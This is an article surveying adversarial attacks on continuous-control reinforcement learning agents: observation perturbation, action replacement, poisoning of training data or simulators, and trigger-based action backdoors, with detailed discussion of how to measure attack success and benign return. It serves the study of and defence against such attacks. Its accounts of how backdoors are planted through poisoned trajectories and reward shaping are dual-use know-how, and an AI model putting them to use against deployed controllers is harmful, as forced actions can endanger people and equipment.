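# Adversarial manipulation of actions in continuous-control reinforcement learning

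## Continuous actions and the ways an adversary can reach them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by acting and receiving numerical rewards. In continuous control, the agent's actions are real numbers, such as a steering angle, a throttle setting or a joint torque. An adversary may want the agent to take one particular action, called the target action and written a†. This concern usually arises in driving, robotics and power grids. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) list falsified sensor readings and altered actuator commands among the threats to industrial controllers.

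A small two-wheeled robot that has to reach a charging dock illustrates the basic terms. Ten times a second it takes an action, which is a pair of wheel speeds (left, right), each between −1 for full reverse and 1 for full ahead. The pair (0.5, 0.5) drives it forward at half speed, and (0.5, −0.5) turns it in place. The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the robot's position, its heading and any obstacles. The robot rarely has access to the full state, so it uses an observation, such as a camera image and some range readings. After each step it receives a reward between 0 and 1, which is higher when it is nearer the dock. Its policy, written π, is the rule that turns a state (in practice an observation) into an action or a probability distribution over actions.

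Two functions measure how well a policy does. The value function V(s) is the total reward the robot can expect from state s to the end of the episode if it follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the same total if the robot first takes action a and then follows its policy. If V(s) is 8 and Q(s, (−1, −1)) is 6, one forced step of full reverse lowers the robot's expected total reward by 2, provided nobody interferes again. The same idea applies when later rewards are discounted by a constant factor per step, as they are in many papers.

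Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible policy as it learns. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines it over K episodes as the sum of V*(s₁) − V(s₁), where s₁ is the starting state, V* is the value of the best policy, and V is the value of the policy the agent used in that episode. If the best policy earns 8 per episode and the agent earns 2, 5 and 7 in its first three, its regret is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. When regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. An agent that learns a true task quickly will also learn a falsified one quickly, so Luo and colleagues could use the victim's regret to bound the amount of manipulation their attack needs.

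### How a continuous policy produces an action

An agent with only a few possible actions can score each one and take the highest-scoring. The deep Q-network (DQN), the best-known agent of this type, has one output unit per action, and *Reward Machines* (2020) gives this as the reason it fails when there are infinitely many actions. Dividing the continuous range into steps makes the number of actions finite, but it can still be very large. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) calculates that an arm with seven joints and three settings per joint already has 3⁷ = 2,187 actions. With 21 settings per joint, the count is about 1.8 billion. The two-wheeled robot would have only 441 actions with 21 settings per wheel, but dividing the range into steps also discards the information that 0.5 and 0.6 are neighbours.

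In deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), Lillicrap and colleagues' own algorithm, one network, the actor, outputs the wheel speeds directly instead of choosing from a menu. A second network, the critic, estimates Q, and the slope of Q with respect to the action gives the direction in which to shift the actor's output. During training, DDPG adds random noise to the action so that the robot tries alternatives; Lillicrap and colleagues switched the noise off for evaluation. TD3, which *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) introduced, keeps the deterministic actor and adds Gaussian noise during training. *On the Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Control for Linear Systems* (2026) still uses DDPG as the benchmark learner.

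Other algorithms draw the action from a Gaussian distribution. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) sets up proximal policy optimization (PPO) with a network that outputs the mean and a separate standard deviation. In some implementations, the network outputs the standard deviation too. The randomness helps exploration, but it can be removed after training. In *A hybrid learning method for system identification and optimal control* (2020), the evaluated controller ignores the learned standard deviation and outputs the mean. The same trained network can therefore be a random or a deterministic policy depending on a deployment setting, and anyone who tests it needs to know which.

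A Gaussian can produce commands outside the wheels' limits. One remedy is clipping, which changes any value above 1 to 1 and any value below −1 to −1. (In PPO, "clipping" instead refers to a cap on how far one update can usefully change the probabilities of actions.) Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, showed that clipping the actions changes the kind of distribution they follow. All the probability beyond a limit moves to the limit itself, while the values in between keep an ordinary density. If the left wheel's mean is 0.8 and its standard deviation is 0.3, about 25% of samples become exactly 1.

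The other remedy is to squash the action into a bounded range. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) applies tanh to each component of the Gaussian sample u, which maps it into the open interval between −1 and 1. The density of the resulting action is the density of u divided by the product of the terms 1 − tanh²(uᵢ), one for each component. In exact arithmetic no sample reaches the limit, but in 32-bit arithmetic tanh(u) rounds to 1 once u passes about 9. DDPG's actor also ends in tanh. A final multiplication then scales the interval to the machine's real command range, as *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) describes.

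Clipping also leaves some doubt about whether the action is the raw sample or the clipped value. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) justifies clipping by treating it as part of the environment, and on this view the action is the raw sample. Suppose the target action is (1, 0.2), the raw sample is (1.3, 0.2), and values above 1 are clipped to 1. The motors receive exactly the target action, but a log of raw samples shows a miss of 0.3.

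### Why "choose action 3" has no direct counterpart

When an agent chooses from a discrete set of actions, an adversary can target one of them by perturbing the observation until that action has the highest score. Any scores that rank the target action first will work, so success depends only on whether the agent picks that action.

The slack disappears when the action is a point in a continuous range. If a policy has a probability density, its chance of landing in a region is the integral of the density over that region, which is zero for a single point. The policy therefore has zero probability of taking any given interior target (one with every component strictly inside its limits), even if the adversary has moved the mean exactly onto it. For example, if the policy is a Gaussian centred on the target a† = (0.5, −0.5) with a standard deviation of 0.3 for each wheel, the robot comes within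 0.05 of the target on both wheels in only about 1.8% of steps.

The probability is not exactly zero in practice, because computers store finitely many numbers. But with 32-bit numbers it is below one in a hundred trillion in this example, which is too small to distinguish from zero by testing.

The probability of outputting an exact target action can be above zero in two cases. The first is when actions are clipped and the target is a boundary target, meaning that every component is at a limit. If the robot draws each wheel's command independently with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.3, clipping makes it output exactly (1, 1) in about 6% of steps. A target with even one interior component, such as (1, 0.2), still has probability zero. The second case is a deterministic policy, which has no density. The adversary must then find an observation at which the actor outputs a†, and such an observation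 may not exist within its reach.

### The routes of attack

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most attacks disturb the agent's observations or the environment it learns from, and that relatively few alter its rewards or actions.

In an observation attack, the adversary disturbs what a trained agent senses while it operates. In the sequence Schott and colleagues describe, the environment produces an observation, the adversary substitutes a slightly different one, the policy acts on the substitute, and the environment transitions from its true state. The disturbance has an effect only if it changes the action. The adversary needs control of the sensor stream or of the scene in front of the sensor. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) records both, from patches placed on objects to the interception of camera data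 before the operating system processes it. To aim at a†, the adversary must also know or be able to learn how the policy responds to changed inputs. The adversary can steer the robot only to actions that its policy outputs for some permitted observation.

In action replacement, the adversary substitutes a different pair of wheel speeds for the pair the policy outputs, before the environment receives it. Schott and colleagues class this as a change to the environment's dynamics, because to the agent the same command appears to have a different effect. The adversary needs control of the link between controller and motors but, on a running machine, hardly any knowledge, because a command written to that link, such as (0.5, −0.5), is delivered exactly as written. The substitution leaves the policy and its output, the commanded action, unchanged. The wheels' realised motion may still differ from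 the delivered command, for example on carpet. During training, the same substitution also affects what the agent learns, because the agent learns from the rewards and states that follow.

The remaining route is to corrupt the training itself, through rewards, stored data or the simulator. Rewards are a target only at this stage; Schott and colleagues leave them out of their framework because a deployed agent no longer uses them. Stored data matter most for algorithms such as DDPG, which keeps up to a million past steps and can learn from steps that another policy generated, so it could easily learn from forged entries too. PPO collects a fresh batch for each round of updates, so an adversary would have to keep forging data. An adversary who controls the simulator can change what an action leads to, for instance how far the robot turns when one wheel reverses.

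All of these require write access to some part of the training process and enough knowledge of the task to predict what the agent will learn from the altered version. The adversary needs no further access after training, except in an action-level backdoor, where it needs only to show the agent a trigger, a pattern in the observation that training has linked to the target action.

### What "white-box" and "black-box" leave open

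Schott and colleagues define a white-box adversary as one that knows the agent's architecture, parameters and training data, and a black-box adversary as one that has little or none of this information and works from observed behaviour. Wu and colleagues add a gray-box category between the two. An adversary that knows the parameters can use the simplest gradient attack, which follows the slope of the network's output with respect to its input and needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Methods that can only query the agent need hundreds or thousands of queries for each disturbed observation, which is difficult against a robot that acts ten times a second.

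Luo and colleagues instead apply "white-box" and "black-box" to the adversary's knowledge of the environment. Their white-box adversary knows the environment well enough to compute the Q-value of any action under any policy. Their black-box adversary doesn't know the environment or the agent's model or algorithm, but it can read every state, action and reward and overwrite any action at any step. A threat model has to state separately what the adversary knows about the agent, what it knows about the environment and what it can control, because neither label specifies all three.

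### One action, a whole policy, or less reward

An action-level aim concerns particular moments, such as making the robot turn on the spot when it reaches the doorway. A policy-level aim assigns a target action to every state, for example so that the robot circles the room and never docks. Luo and colleagues count a learned policy as a success only if its action is close enough to the assigned one in every state and at every step, which is far more demanding than requiring one turn at the right moment. The simplest policy-level target is the same action a† in every state.

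Many attacks have neither aim and try only to lower the agent's total reward, through any actions that do so. Others steer the agent to a chosen state, such as a collision, without specifying the actions that lead there. Results from both kinds of attack are poor evidence of whether an adversary can force a target action. The robot's return can fall from 8 to 3 without any output near a†, and in the earlier example one perfectly executed forced reversal lowers it only from 8 to 6. To test whether an adversary can choose the action, a tester has to record the actions.

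Targeted attacks were first developed for discrete actions. They came from image classification, where the adversary chooses which wrong label the classifier should output. Schott and colleagues trace the move into reinforcement learning to 2017, when researchers used such attacks on DQN agents. The "enchanting attack" of the same year predicted future states, picked the action leading to the worst one, and altered the observation so that the agent would take it. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier attack on learning agents whose cost bound includes the number of available actions as a factor, so the bound becomes infinite for continuous actions such as a pair of wheel speeds. They also judged that an agent could hardly learn one exact policy out of infinitely many. Their definition of success therefore accepts any action within a chosen distance τ of the target, a tolerance that discrete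 actions don't need.

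## Stating the target action and the tolerance

To test whether an adversary can force an action, a tester has to specify the target action a†, a distance measure d, and a tolerance τ. An action is a hit if it lies in the target set {a : d(a, a†) ≤ τ}. If the two-wheeled robot's target is (0.5, −0.5) and the tolerance is 0.05 on each wheel, then (0.47, −0.54) is a hit and (0.5, −0.44) is a miss.

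The tester also has to say what each component of the action controls. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the same target, (1, 1), for two robots. For the robot crossing an intersection, the components were the left and right wheel speeds, so the target meant full speed straight ahead. For the robot carrying a ball on a plate, they were forward speed and turning speed, so the target meant a sharp left turn at full speed. What the tolerance means physically also depends on how the components are scaled. If the range from −1 to 1 stands for steering angles from −30° to 30°, a tolerance of 0.1 is 3°.

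### Published definitions

Luo and colleagues require the learned policy to stay close to the target policy in every state, but let the adversary choose the distance function. Their experiments used Euclidean distance, with a tolerance that grew with the number of action components. They measured the share of 100,000 steps on which the learned policy's action was within this tolerance of the target action, which is a weaker criterion than their definition.

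The other three definitions come from papers on action-level backdoors. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also uses Euclidean distance, with a fixed tolerance of 0.05. Rathbun and colleagues measure the largest error in any component and accept up to 0.2. *TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) attacks pretrained models that predict the next action from a sequence of past states, actions and returns. It requires every component to be within the same threshold of its target, and it shows the trigger at only one step per episode.

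| Work | Condition for a hit | Tolerance τ | Success rate is the share of | Benign performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Euclidean distance from the target policy's action ≤ τ | 0.0625, 0.31 and 0.497 for 1, 2 and 5 components | steps, in states that the target policy visits | no separate measure; return compared with the target policy's |
| Ma and colleagues | Euclidean distance from a† ≤ τ | 0.05 | trigger occurrences | return rescaled between a lower and an upper bound |
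| Rathbun and colleagues | largest component error ≤ τ | 0.2 | triggered states | return in the task's own units |
| Dai and colleagues | largest component error ≤ τ | one threshold for all components | 100 episodes, with one triggered step in each | return divided by the clean policy's return |

### Which distance

The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared component errors. The maximum-coordinate distance is the largest error in any single component. Rathbun and colleagues chose it because they found it the most effective for their attack and the easiest to interpret.

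The two can disagree about the same action. Suppose a machine has six joints and each torque is off by 0.03. The maximum-coordinate distance is 0.03, which passes a limit of 0.05. The Euclidean distance is 0.03 × √6, or about 0.073, which fails it. The reverse cannot happen, because no single error can exceed the Euclidean distance. In general, with n components,

maximum-coordinate distance ≤ Euclidean distance ≤ √n × maximum-coordinate distance.

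With six action components, an agent would have to keep every error below about 0.02 to be sure of meeting Ma and colleagues' Euclidean limit of 0.05. Rathbun and colleagues' limit of 0.2 on the largest error allows a Euclidean distance of up to 0.49. Their target set therefore has about 50,000 times the volume of Ma and colleagues' set.

Part of the difference between Luo and colleagues' tolerances comes from the number of action components. If the error is the same in every component, a tolerance of 0.31 with two components and one of 0.497 with five both allow about 0.22 per component. If the error falls entirely on one component, a tolerance of 0.497 allows an error of about a quarter of that component's range from −1 to 1.

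### Which version of the action

An attack on a Gaussian policy such as PPO's can be scored on the mean, the raw sample or the clipped sample. Ma et al. and Rathbun et al. both attack PPO agents, but neither group specifies which of these it used to calculate its success rates.

The choice can greatly change the result. Suppose a trigger moves the robot's mean action to exactly (1, 1) but leaves the standard deviation at 0.3 for each wheel, and the tolerance is 0.2 per wheel.

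- Scoring the mean gives a success rate of 100%.
- Scoring clipped samples gives 56%, because each wheel has a 75% chance of receiving at least 0.8.
- Scoring raw samples gives 25%, because values above 1.2 now count as misses as well.

The target action is best stated in terms of the command that the deployed controller sends to the motors. This command is the policy's mean action if the operator turns the noise off, and the clipped sample otherwise.

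### One step, many steps or every state

Dai and colleagues trigger the attack at a single step, which suits an adversary who needs one wrong action at a critical moment. Ma and colleagues count every occurrence of the trigger, so long episodes weigh more than short ones. If an agent hits the target on all 90 steps of one episode and on none of the 10 steps of another, its success rate is 90% by steps, but the attack worked in only one of the two episodes. Repeated triggering also changes what the test measures, since the first forced action may put the robot in states it would never normally reach.

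In Luo and colleagues' best reported black-box result for their two-component task, 99.1% of steps were within the tolerance. Their definition covers every state, so a policy that misses on the other 0.9% does not meet it. They took the test states from runs of the target policy, and the learned policy may visit other states when it is in control.

A tester can also require a series of hits. If each action hits with probability 0.9 and the misses are independent, the probability of ten hits in a row is 35%. If the misses cluster in a few episodes, it can be as high as 90%. A single-step success rate therefore cannot replace a test of the whole series.

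At the other extreme, a criterion may require only that one component fall in some interval. A random command between −1 and 1 comes within 0.05 of a given interior value 5% of the time in one component, but only once in 64 million tries in all six components at once. A one-component criterion can also count as success something the agent does without the attack. When Rathbun and colleagues ran their ball-carrying robot on real hardware, it drove forward with or without the trigger, and only its turning changed. Scoring forward speed alone would have made the trigger look effective even if it had done nothing. A tester should therefore also measure how often the criterion is met without the attack.

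### From an average distance to a hit rate

Ma and colleagues and Rathbun and colleagues both state the adversary's aim as a small average distance from a†, but report hit rates. Markov's inequality connects the two. Let D be the distance between the agent's action and a†. D is never negative, and every miss adds more than τ to the total from which the average comes, so

P(D > τ) ≤ E[D] / τ.

If the average distance from the target action is 0.05, at most 0.05 / 0.2 = 25% of actions can miss by more than 0.2, so the hit rate at that tolerance is at least 75%. At a tolerance of 0.05, the same average gives no useful lower bound on the hit rate. Guaranteeing a 95% hit rate at a tolerance of 0.2 would require an average distance of 0.01 or less.

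The true hit rate is often higher than the bound, but the average distance alone does not show by how much. One agent could take a† exactly on three-quarters of steps and miss by slightly more than 0.2 on the rest. Another could miss by exactly 0.05 on every step. Both have an average distance of about 0.05. At a tolerance of 0.2, the first agent's hit rate is 75% and the second's is 100%, even though the second never takes a† exactly.

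Both sides of the inequality must use the same distance measure. With six components, an average maximum-coordinate distance of 0.05 could mean an average Euclidean distance of 0.12. Using that Euclidean average raises the bound on how often the Euclidean distance exceeds 0.2 from 25% to 61%.

A hit rate is even less informative about the average distance. If the target is (1, 1), 90% of actions are within 0.2 of it, and the rest are at full reverse, the average distance could be 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.38.

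The average distance from the target also differs from the average action's distance from the target. Rathbun and colleagues' objective averages the distance over sampled actions, so it penalises random spread. When the robot's mean action is exactly on target and the standard deviation is 0.3, the average action has distance zero, but the raw samples have an average maximum-coordinate distance of about 0.34.

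### Choosing the tolerance from the harm

Rathbun and colleagues say that making the agent take the exact action is "not necessarily the adversary's goal". The adversary usually wants an outcome, such as a collision, that many actions may produce. A tester can work out which actions cause that outcome in the states of interest and choose the target set from among them. Every hit is then harmful, although some misses may be too.

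Suppose the robot's wheels are 25 centimetres apart and have a top speed of half a metre per second, and the robot is facing a staircase 10 centimetres away. If an adversary holds the command at (1, 1) for one second, the robot goes over the edge. Any command of at least 0.2 on both wheels, held for the same time, also gets it to the edge, so the right tolerance around (1, 1) is 0.8. A test with a tolerance of 0.05 would record (0.9, 0.9) as a failed attack, even though the robot still goes over the edge.

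An adversary who wants to point the robot in a particular direction needs more precision. The command (0.5, −0.5) turns the robot by about 115° in one second. The command (0.55, −0.55) turns it about 11° further, while (0.55, −0.45) turns it by the same 115° but makes it drift about 2 centimetres. Both commands are off by 0.05 on each wheel, so their errors are equal in both Euclidean and maximum-coordinate distance. If only the direction matters, the tester should set the tolerance on the difference between the wheel speeds.

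In Luo and colleagues' simplest task, a seemingly small tolerance can defeat the purpose of the target. A slider moves along a rail by twice the commanded action and falls off at a distance of 1 from the centre. The target policy keeps it within 0.7 of the centre. A tolerance of 0.0625 in the action allows an error of 0.125 in position, so when the target action would take the slider to 0.7, an action that counts as a hit can take it to 0.825, which is still on the rail but outside the zone the target policy was designed to keep it in.

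### Why success rates do not rank attacks

Ma and colleagues and Rathbun and colleagues both tested versions of an older backdoor attack, TrojDRL, on Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints. Ma and colleagues counted an action as a success if it was within a Euclidean distance of 0.05 of the target, and they report a success rate of 95.2%. Rathbun and colleagues required only that each component be within 0.2 of the target, yet they report 20.3%. Any action that meets the first definition also meets the second, so if the trained agents had behaved alike, the second rate would have been at least as high as the first.

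The gap must therefore come from other differences between the experiments. The two groups used different physics simulators. Ma and colleagues took only TrojDRL's reward rule, which gives a reward of 1 when the action matches the target and −1 otherwise, whereas Rathbun and colleagues made the reward depend on the distance from the target. Ma and colleagues also averaged over two target actions, full positive and full negative torque, while Rathbun and colleagues used only full negative torque. The choice of target alone can change the success rate, which ranged from 11% to 100% across target actions on one of Dai and colleagues' walking tasks.

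An average success rate can mix definitions of a hit even within one paper. Ma and colleagues report an overall success rate of 85.0% across 13 combinations of task and learning algorithm. Four have discrete actions, where a hit means an exact match, and average 87.6%. The nine with continuous actions average 83.9%.

A fair comparison applies the same definition of success to every agent's logged actions. For a fixed log, loosening the tolerance can only raise the success rate or leave it unchanged. This does not hold if the tolerance also affects training. In Ma and colleagues' attack, the tolerance determines which training steps earn the backdoor reward, and they found that performance did not rise steadily as they loosened it. They suggest that a looser tolerance blurs the link between the trigger and the target action. A tester can avoid this problem by training the agent once and plotting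 its success rate against a range of tolerances, which also lets readers choose their own tolerance.

### Why benign return belongs beside the success rate

A policy that outputs (1, 1) in every state has a 100% success rate for that target action, with or without a trigger, but it is useless as a controller and nobody who tested it would deploy it. A backdoor is a threat only if the agent still does its job well enough to be accepted, so the success rate should be reported with the benign return.

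Some published attacks come close to this extreme. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Ma and colleagues tried adding 10 to the reward whenever the action matched the target. The success rate was 99.4%, but benign performance was only 0.218 on a scale where 1 is the upper bound. In Rathbun and colleagues' simulated intersection task, an adapted version of an earlier attack, SleeperNets, succeeded more often than their own attack, 99.8% against 92.3%. Its benign return averaged 158.6 with a standard deviation of 137.7, compared with 238.4 and 2.1 for clean agents. Some of the poisoned agents therefore probably kept most of their return while others lost nearly all of it, and those that kept it could still pass an acceptance test despite the low average.

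Averaging returns across tasks requires a common scale. Ma and colleagues use (G − L) / (U − L), where G is the return and L and U are lower and upper bounds, and limit the result to between 0 and 1. The score depends on whether the lower bound is the worst possible return or the average return of a random policy. If the robot earns 5 and the upper bound is 8, a lower bound of 0 gives 0.63 and a lower bound of 2 gives 0.5. Dai and colleagues divide by the clean policy's return, which works only if returns are positive. On a simulated reaching task, TrojDRL lowered the return of Rathbun and colleagues' agent from −5.4 to −15.8. Division would give 2.9, which would wrongly suggest that the agent had improved.

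Ma and colleagues combine benign performance B and success rate S into one score, their harmonic mean:

2BS / (B + S).

The harmonic mean of the agent's performance, B, and the attack's success, S, is close to zero if either number is, so an attack that ruins the agent scores poorly even if it always succeeds. With B = 0.2 and S = 1, the harmonic mean is 0.33, while the ordinary average is 0.6.

Ma and colleagues calculate the score for each case before averaging, as do Dai and colleagues, and the order matters. When Dai and colleagues tested an earlier attack, Baffle, on a simulated walker, its average success rate was 0.328 and its average benign performance was 0.581. The harmonic mean of those two averages is 0.42, but the average of the separate scores was 0.000. In every run, either the backdoor or the agent's normal behaviour failed almost completely, so no run produced a usable attack.

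The combined score still cannot replace its two parts. An attack with 90% success and benign performance of 0.6 scores 0.72, and so does one with 60% success and benign performance of 0.9. The owner of the first agent would probably notice a problem. The second agent could be deployed and take the target action more than half the time when the trigger appears.

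## Estimating how hard a target action is to hit

Before running an attack, a tester can calculate how often the agent's actions would fall in the target set by chance. The tester needs this baseline to interpret the attack's success rate. Some attacks work by rewarding the agent when it takes the target action, and the baseline also shows whether the agent will ever do so.

### Before the agent has learned anything

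Take an agent that draws each of its d action components independently and uniformly from −1 to 1, and use the maximum-coordinate distance. If the target is at least τ from every limit, the acceptable interval in each component has length 2τ, out of a range of length 2. Each component therefore hits with probability τ, and all of them must hit at once:

P(hit) = τ^d.

With a tolerance of 0.2, the two-wheeled robot has a probability of 0.2² = 0.04 of hitting the target by accident at each step. At ten actions a second, this happens about once every 2.5 seconds. For a simulated runner with six joints, the probability is 0.2⁶ = 0.000064, or once in 15,625 steps. With 17 action components, it is about one in 760 billion.

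Under the Euclidean distance, the target set is a ball instead of a cube. In six dimensions, the ball fills about 8% of the cube that encloses it. At Ma and colleagues' tolerance of 0.05, a uniformly random six-component action hits an interior target about once in 790 million steps.

A boundary target is even harder for this agent to hit, because half of the interval around each limit lies outside the range. The probability falls to (τ/2)^d, which is one in a million for six components and a tolerance of 0.2.

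These numbers matter most for attacks that change only the reward. If an adversary shows the trigger on 10,000 training steps and the six-joint agent acts uniformly at random, the expected number of hits is 0.64 for an interior target and 0.01 for a boundary target. The agent would then learn almost nothing about where the target is from a reward that depends only on hits. Ma and colleagues attribute failed attacks in continuous tasks to such rarely chosen targets, so they write the target action into some of the training records. With a reward that rises as the action approaches the target, like the one Rathbun and colleagues used, the agent can also learn before its first hit.

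### Clipping and squashing

Most agents do not start out uniform. Common implementations of PPO begin with a Gaussian whose mean is near 0 and whose standard deviation is 1 in every component, and then clip the sample. With Φ as the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, the probability that piles up at the lower limit is

P(a = −1) = Φ(−1) ≈ 0.159.

The probability of landing within 0.2 of zero is Φ(0.2) − Φ(−0.2), which is also about 0.159. This agent is therefore about as likely to output the limit exactly as to come within 0.2 of the centre, and its probability of outputting exactly zero is zero. Fujita and Maeda distinguish clipping from truncation, which discards out-of-range values and rescales the probability of the rest. With a truncated Gaussian, the probability of outputting the limit exactly would also be zero.

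The table compares three starting distributions for an agent with six action components and a tolerance of 0.2. The squashed agent applies tanh to the same standard Gaussian.

| Starting distribution | Within 0.2 of all zeros | Within 0.2 of all −1 | Exactly all −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 in 15,625 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Gaussian, clipped | 1 in 63,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 63,000 |
| Gaussian, squashed | 1 in 58,000 | 1 in 158,000 | 0 |

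Clipping makes the boundary target easier to hit than the central one, whereas the other two distributions make the boundary target harder to hit. A tester therefore needs to know how the agent produces its actions to judge how hard a target is to hit.

Clipping also affects interior targets that are close to a limit. With a tolerance τ of 0.2, the target set around 0.79 ends at 0.99, just short of the limit at 1, and one component of the clipped Gaussian hits it 12% of the time. The target set around 0.81 includes the limit, where clipping concentrates probability, so the hit rate rises to 27%. An interior target tests precision only if it is more than τ away from every limit.

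Rounding aside, a tanh-squashed policy never outputs the action limit exactly, but with a tolerance of 0.2, any pre-tanh value above 1.1 counts as hitting a target of 1. The policy's approximate hit rate can therefore approach 100% while its exact hit rate stays at zero.

Even when actions are clipped, a policy that lands near the limit more often than another may land exactly on it less often. *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a one-component example in which two methods fit a Gaussian to actions concentrated near −1. The first fit has a mean of −0.907 and a standard deviation of 0.105, and clipping turns 18.8% of its samples into exactly −1. The second has a mean of −0.953 and a standard deviation of 0.025, and clipping turns only 3.3% of its samples into exactly −1. If any action within 0.2 of −1 counts as a hit, the first fit hits about 85% of the time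 and the second almost always.

### Noise after a successful attack

An attack may succeed completely in moving the policy's mean onto the target and still miss on many steps, because the policy adds noise. If the standard deviation is σ in every component and the target is more than τ from every limit, the hit rate is

P(hit) = (2Φ(τ/σ) − 1)^d.

With τ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, each component hits 95.4% of the time, so the agent hits on 76% of steps with six components and 45% with 17. A modest reduction in σ, to about 0.076 with six components or 0.067 with 17, would raise the agent's hit rate to 95%.

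Trained policies can be much noisier than that. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a simulated pair of legs to walk, and the policy for the 14-motor version ended training with a standard deviation of about 0.2. If an adversary moved that policy's mean exactly onto an interior target without changing the noise, the hit rate at a tolerance of 0.2 would be 0.4%.

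This penalty doesn't apply to targets at the action limits. Under clipping, the adversary can push the mean so far past the limit that nearly every sampled action is clipped to it. With σ = 0.1 and a mean of 1.4 in all 17 components, the agent outputs exactly 1 in every component on more than 99.9% of steps. Squashing also reduces the noise, because tanh flattens near the limits. Noise of 0.1 before tanh shrinks to about 0.02 when the action is near 0.9.

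Switching off the noise would remove the difference, but an operator may be unwilling to do so because the policy may perform worse without it. In one of He and colleagues' settings, a squashed policy controlling 80 simulated muscles earned an average return of 13,829 with noise and 899 without it. On a second task, making a simulated dog stand, the same kind of policy did slightly better without noise.

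### How often a clean agent hits the target anyway

The chance calculations describe an untrained agent. By the end of training, even an unattacked agent may spend most of its time at the limits. When He and colleagues trained a clipped Gaussian policy for the 80 muscles, 87.9% of its commands were exactly at a limit.

They then used the same visited states to measure the effects of the mean and the noise separately. With the noise set to zero, 82.1% of commands were still exactly at a limit, because the means lay outside the allowed range. With the means moved to the centre and the learned noise kept, 75.6% were at a limit. Either cause alone was enough to put most commands at a limit, so reducing the noise would not have made this controller avoid the limits.

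Training details that seem unrelated to any attack can change this baseline. For example, PPO often includes a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. For squashed policies on the muscle task, He and colleagues found that 71% of commands were close to a limit (within 5% of the range) when the bonus was based on the entropy of the Gaussian before squashing, compared with 30% with no bonus and 19% when it was based on the entropy of the squashed action.

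Policies also favour the limits of their action range in tasks that don't involve muscles. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) reports that trained Gaussian policies tend towards bang-bang control, switching between the extremes of the range. In a task where the agent swings up a pole on a cart and then balances it, the swing-up used extreme actions and the balancing used actions near zero. For such an agent, full force is an easy target during the swing-up, and zero is an easy target during balancing.

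An agent is most likely to hit the target action without an attack when the action has few components. If the muscle policy's commands split evenly between the two limits, any one muscle would be at a given limit on about 44% of steps without an attack. A specified combination of all 80 muscles could still be extremely rare. In Pendulum, one of the tasks Ma and colleagues tested, the action has a single component, and the targets are maximum torque to the left or right. The baseline test for such an attack should show a clean agent the same trigger in the same states. This also catches cases in which the altered observation drives the agent to a limit without any backdoor.

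### What happened when the target changed

Dai and colleagues tested the effect of target choice by varying the target action while keeping the attack on each task fixed. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which have six action components each, they used the older attack Baffle. They altered 10% of the recorded trajectories, adding the trigger to the states and setting the action to the target and the reward to 4. On Hopper, which has three action components, they used their own attack, TrojanTO. The table gives the success rates.

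| Target action | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| All −1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All 0 | 51.3% | 77.7% | 11.0% |
| Fixed random values | 41.3% | 42.0% | 24.3% |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on | 51.3% | 50.7% | 41.3% |
| 0.5 and −0.5 alternating | 43.5% | 16.0% | 25.3% |

The comparison is fair within each column, where boundary targets were much easier to hit than interior ones. Comparing Hopper with the other two tasks would confuse the effect of the task with that of the attack. Among the interior targets, all zeros was the easiest to hit on HalfCheetah and the hardest on Walker2d, so it can't be used to represent the others.

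The shape of the output layer is a more likely cause of the gap than random exploration. The models don't need to discover the target action by exploring, because the poisoned data contain it and the models learn to reproduce recorded actions. The original Decision Transformer, one of the models that Dai and colleagues attacked, ends in tanh. With a tolerance of 0.1, any value above 1.47 before tanh would hit the target 1, but only values between about −0.1 and 0.1 would hit the target 0, so the second target requires a more precise output. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the output layer.

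A stronger attack can reach many interior targets. In their main comparison, Dai and colleagues used TrojanTO on three types of model and six tasks. On Walker2d, all three models hit the all-1 target every time. For the two interior targets, the rising sequence and the fixed random values, the results were:

- 100% and 97% with the Decision Transformer
- 100% and 98.5% with the Decision ConvFormer
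- 14.5% and 11% with the Graph Decision Transformer.

A tester who had tried only the boundary target would have rated the three models as equally vulnerable.

The number of action components did not predict difficulty well here. With the Decision Transformer, TrojanTO hit the two interior targets on only 2% and 7% of attempts on Hopper, whose actions have three components, but on every attempt on HalfCheetah, whose actions have six. On a kitchen task with nine components, it succeeded at least 80% of the time with every model. τ^d measures how often an untrained agent hits a target by chance, so it should not be used as a general measure of difficulty for attacks that supply the target action themselves.

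Across all 18 combinations of model and task, TrojanTO's average success rate was 98% when every component of the target action was 1, about 63% for the random values and 55% for the rising sequence. The 55% probably understates how well the attack hits targets inside the allowed range. The sequence rises by 0.1 per component, so in Pen, which has 24 action components, it would reach 2.3, far outside that range, and every attack scored zero on it. Without Pen, the average is 66%, still well below the 98% for the boundary target.

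### Choosing a fair set of targets

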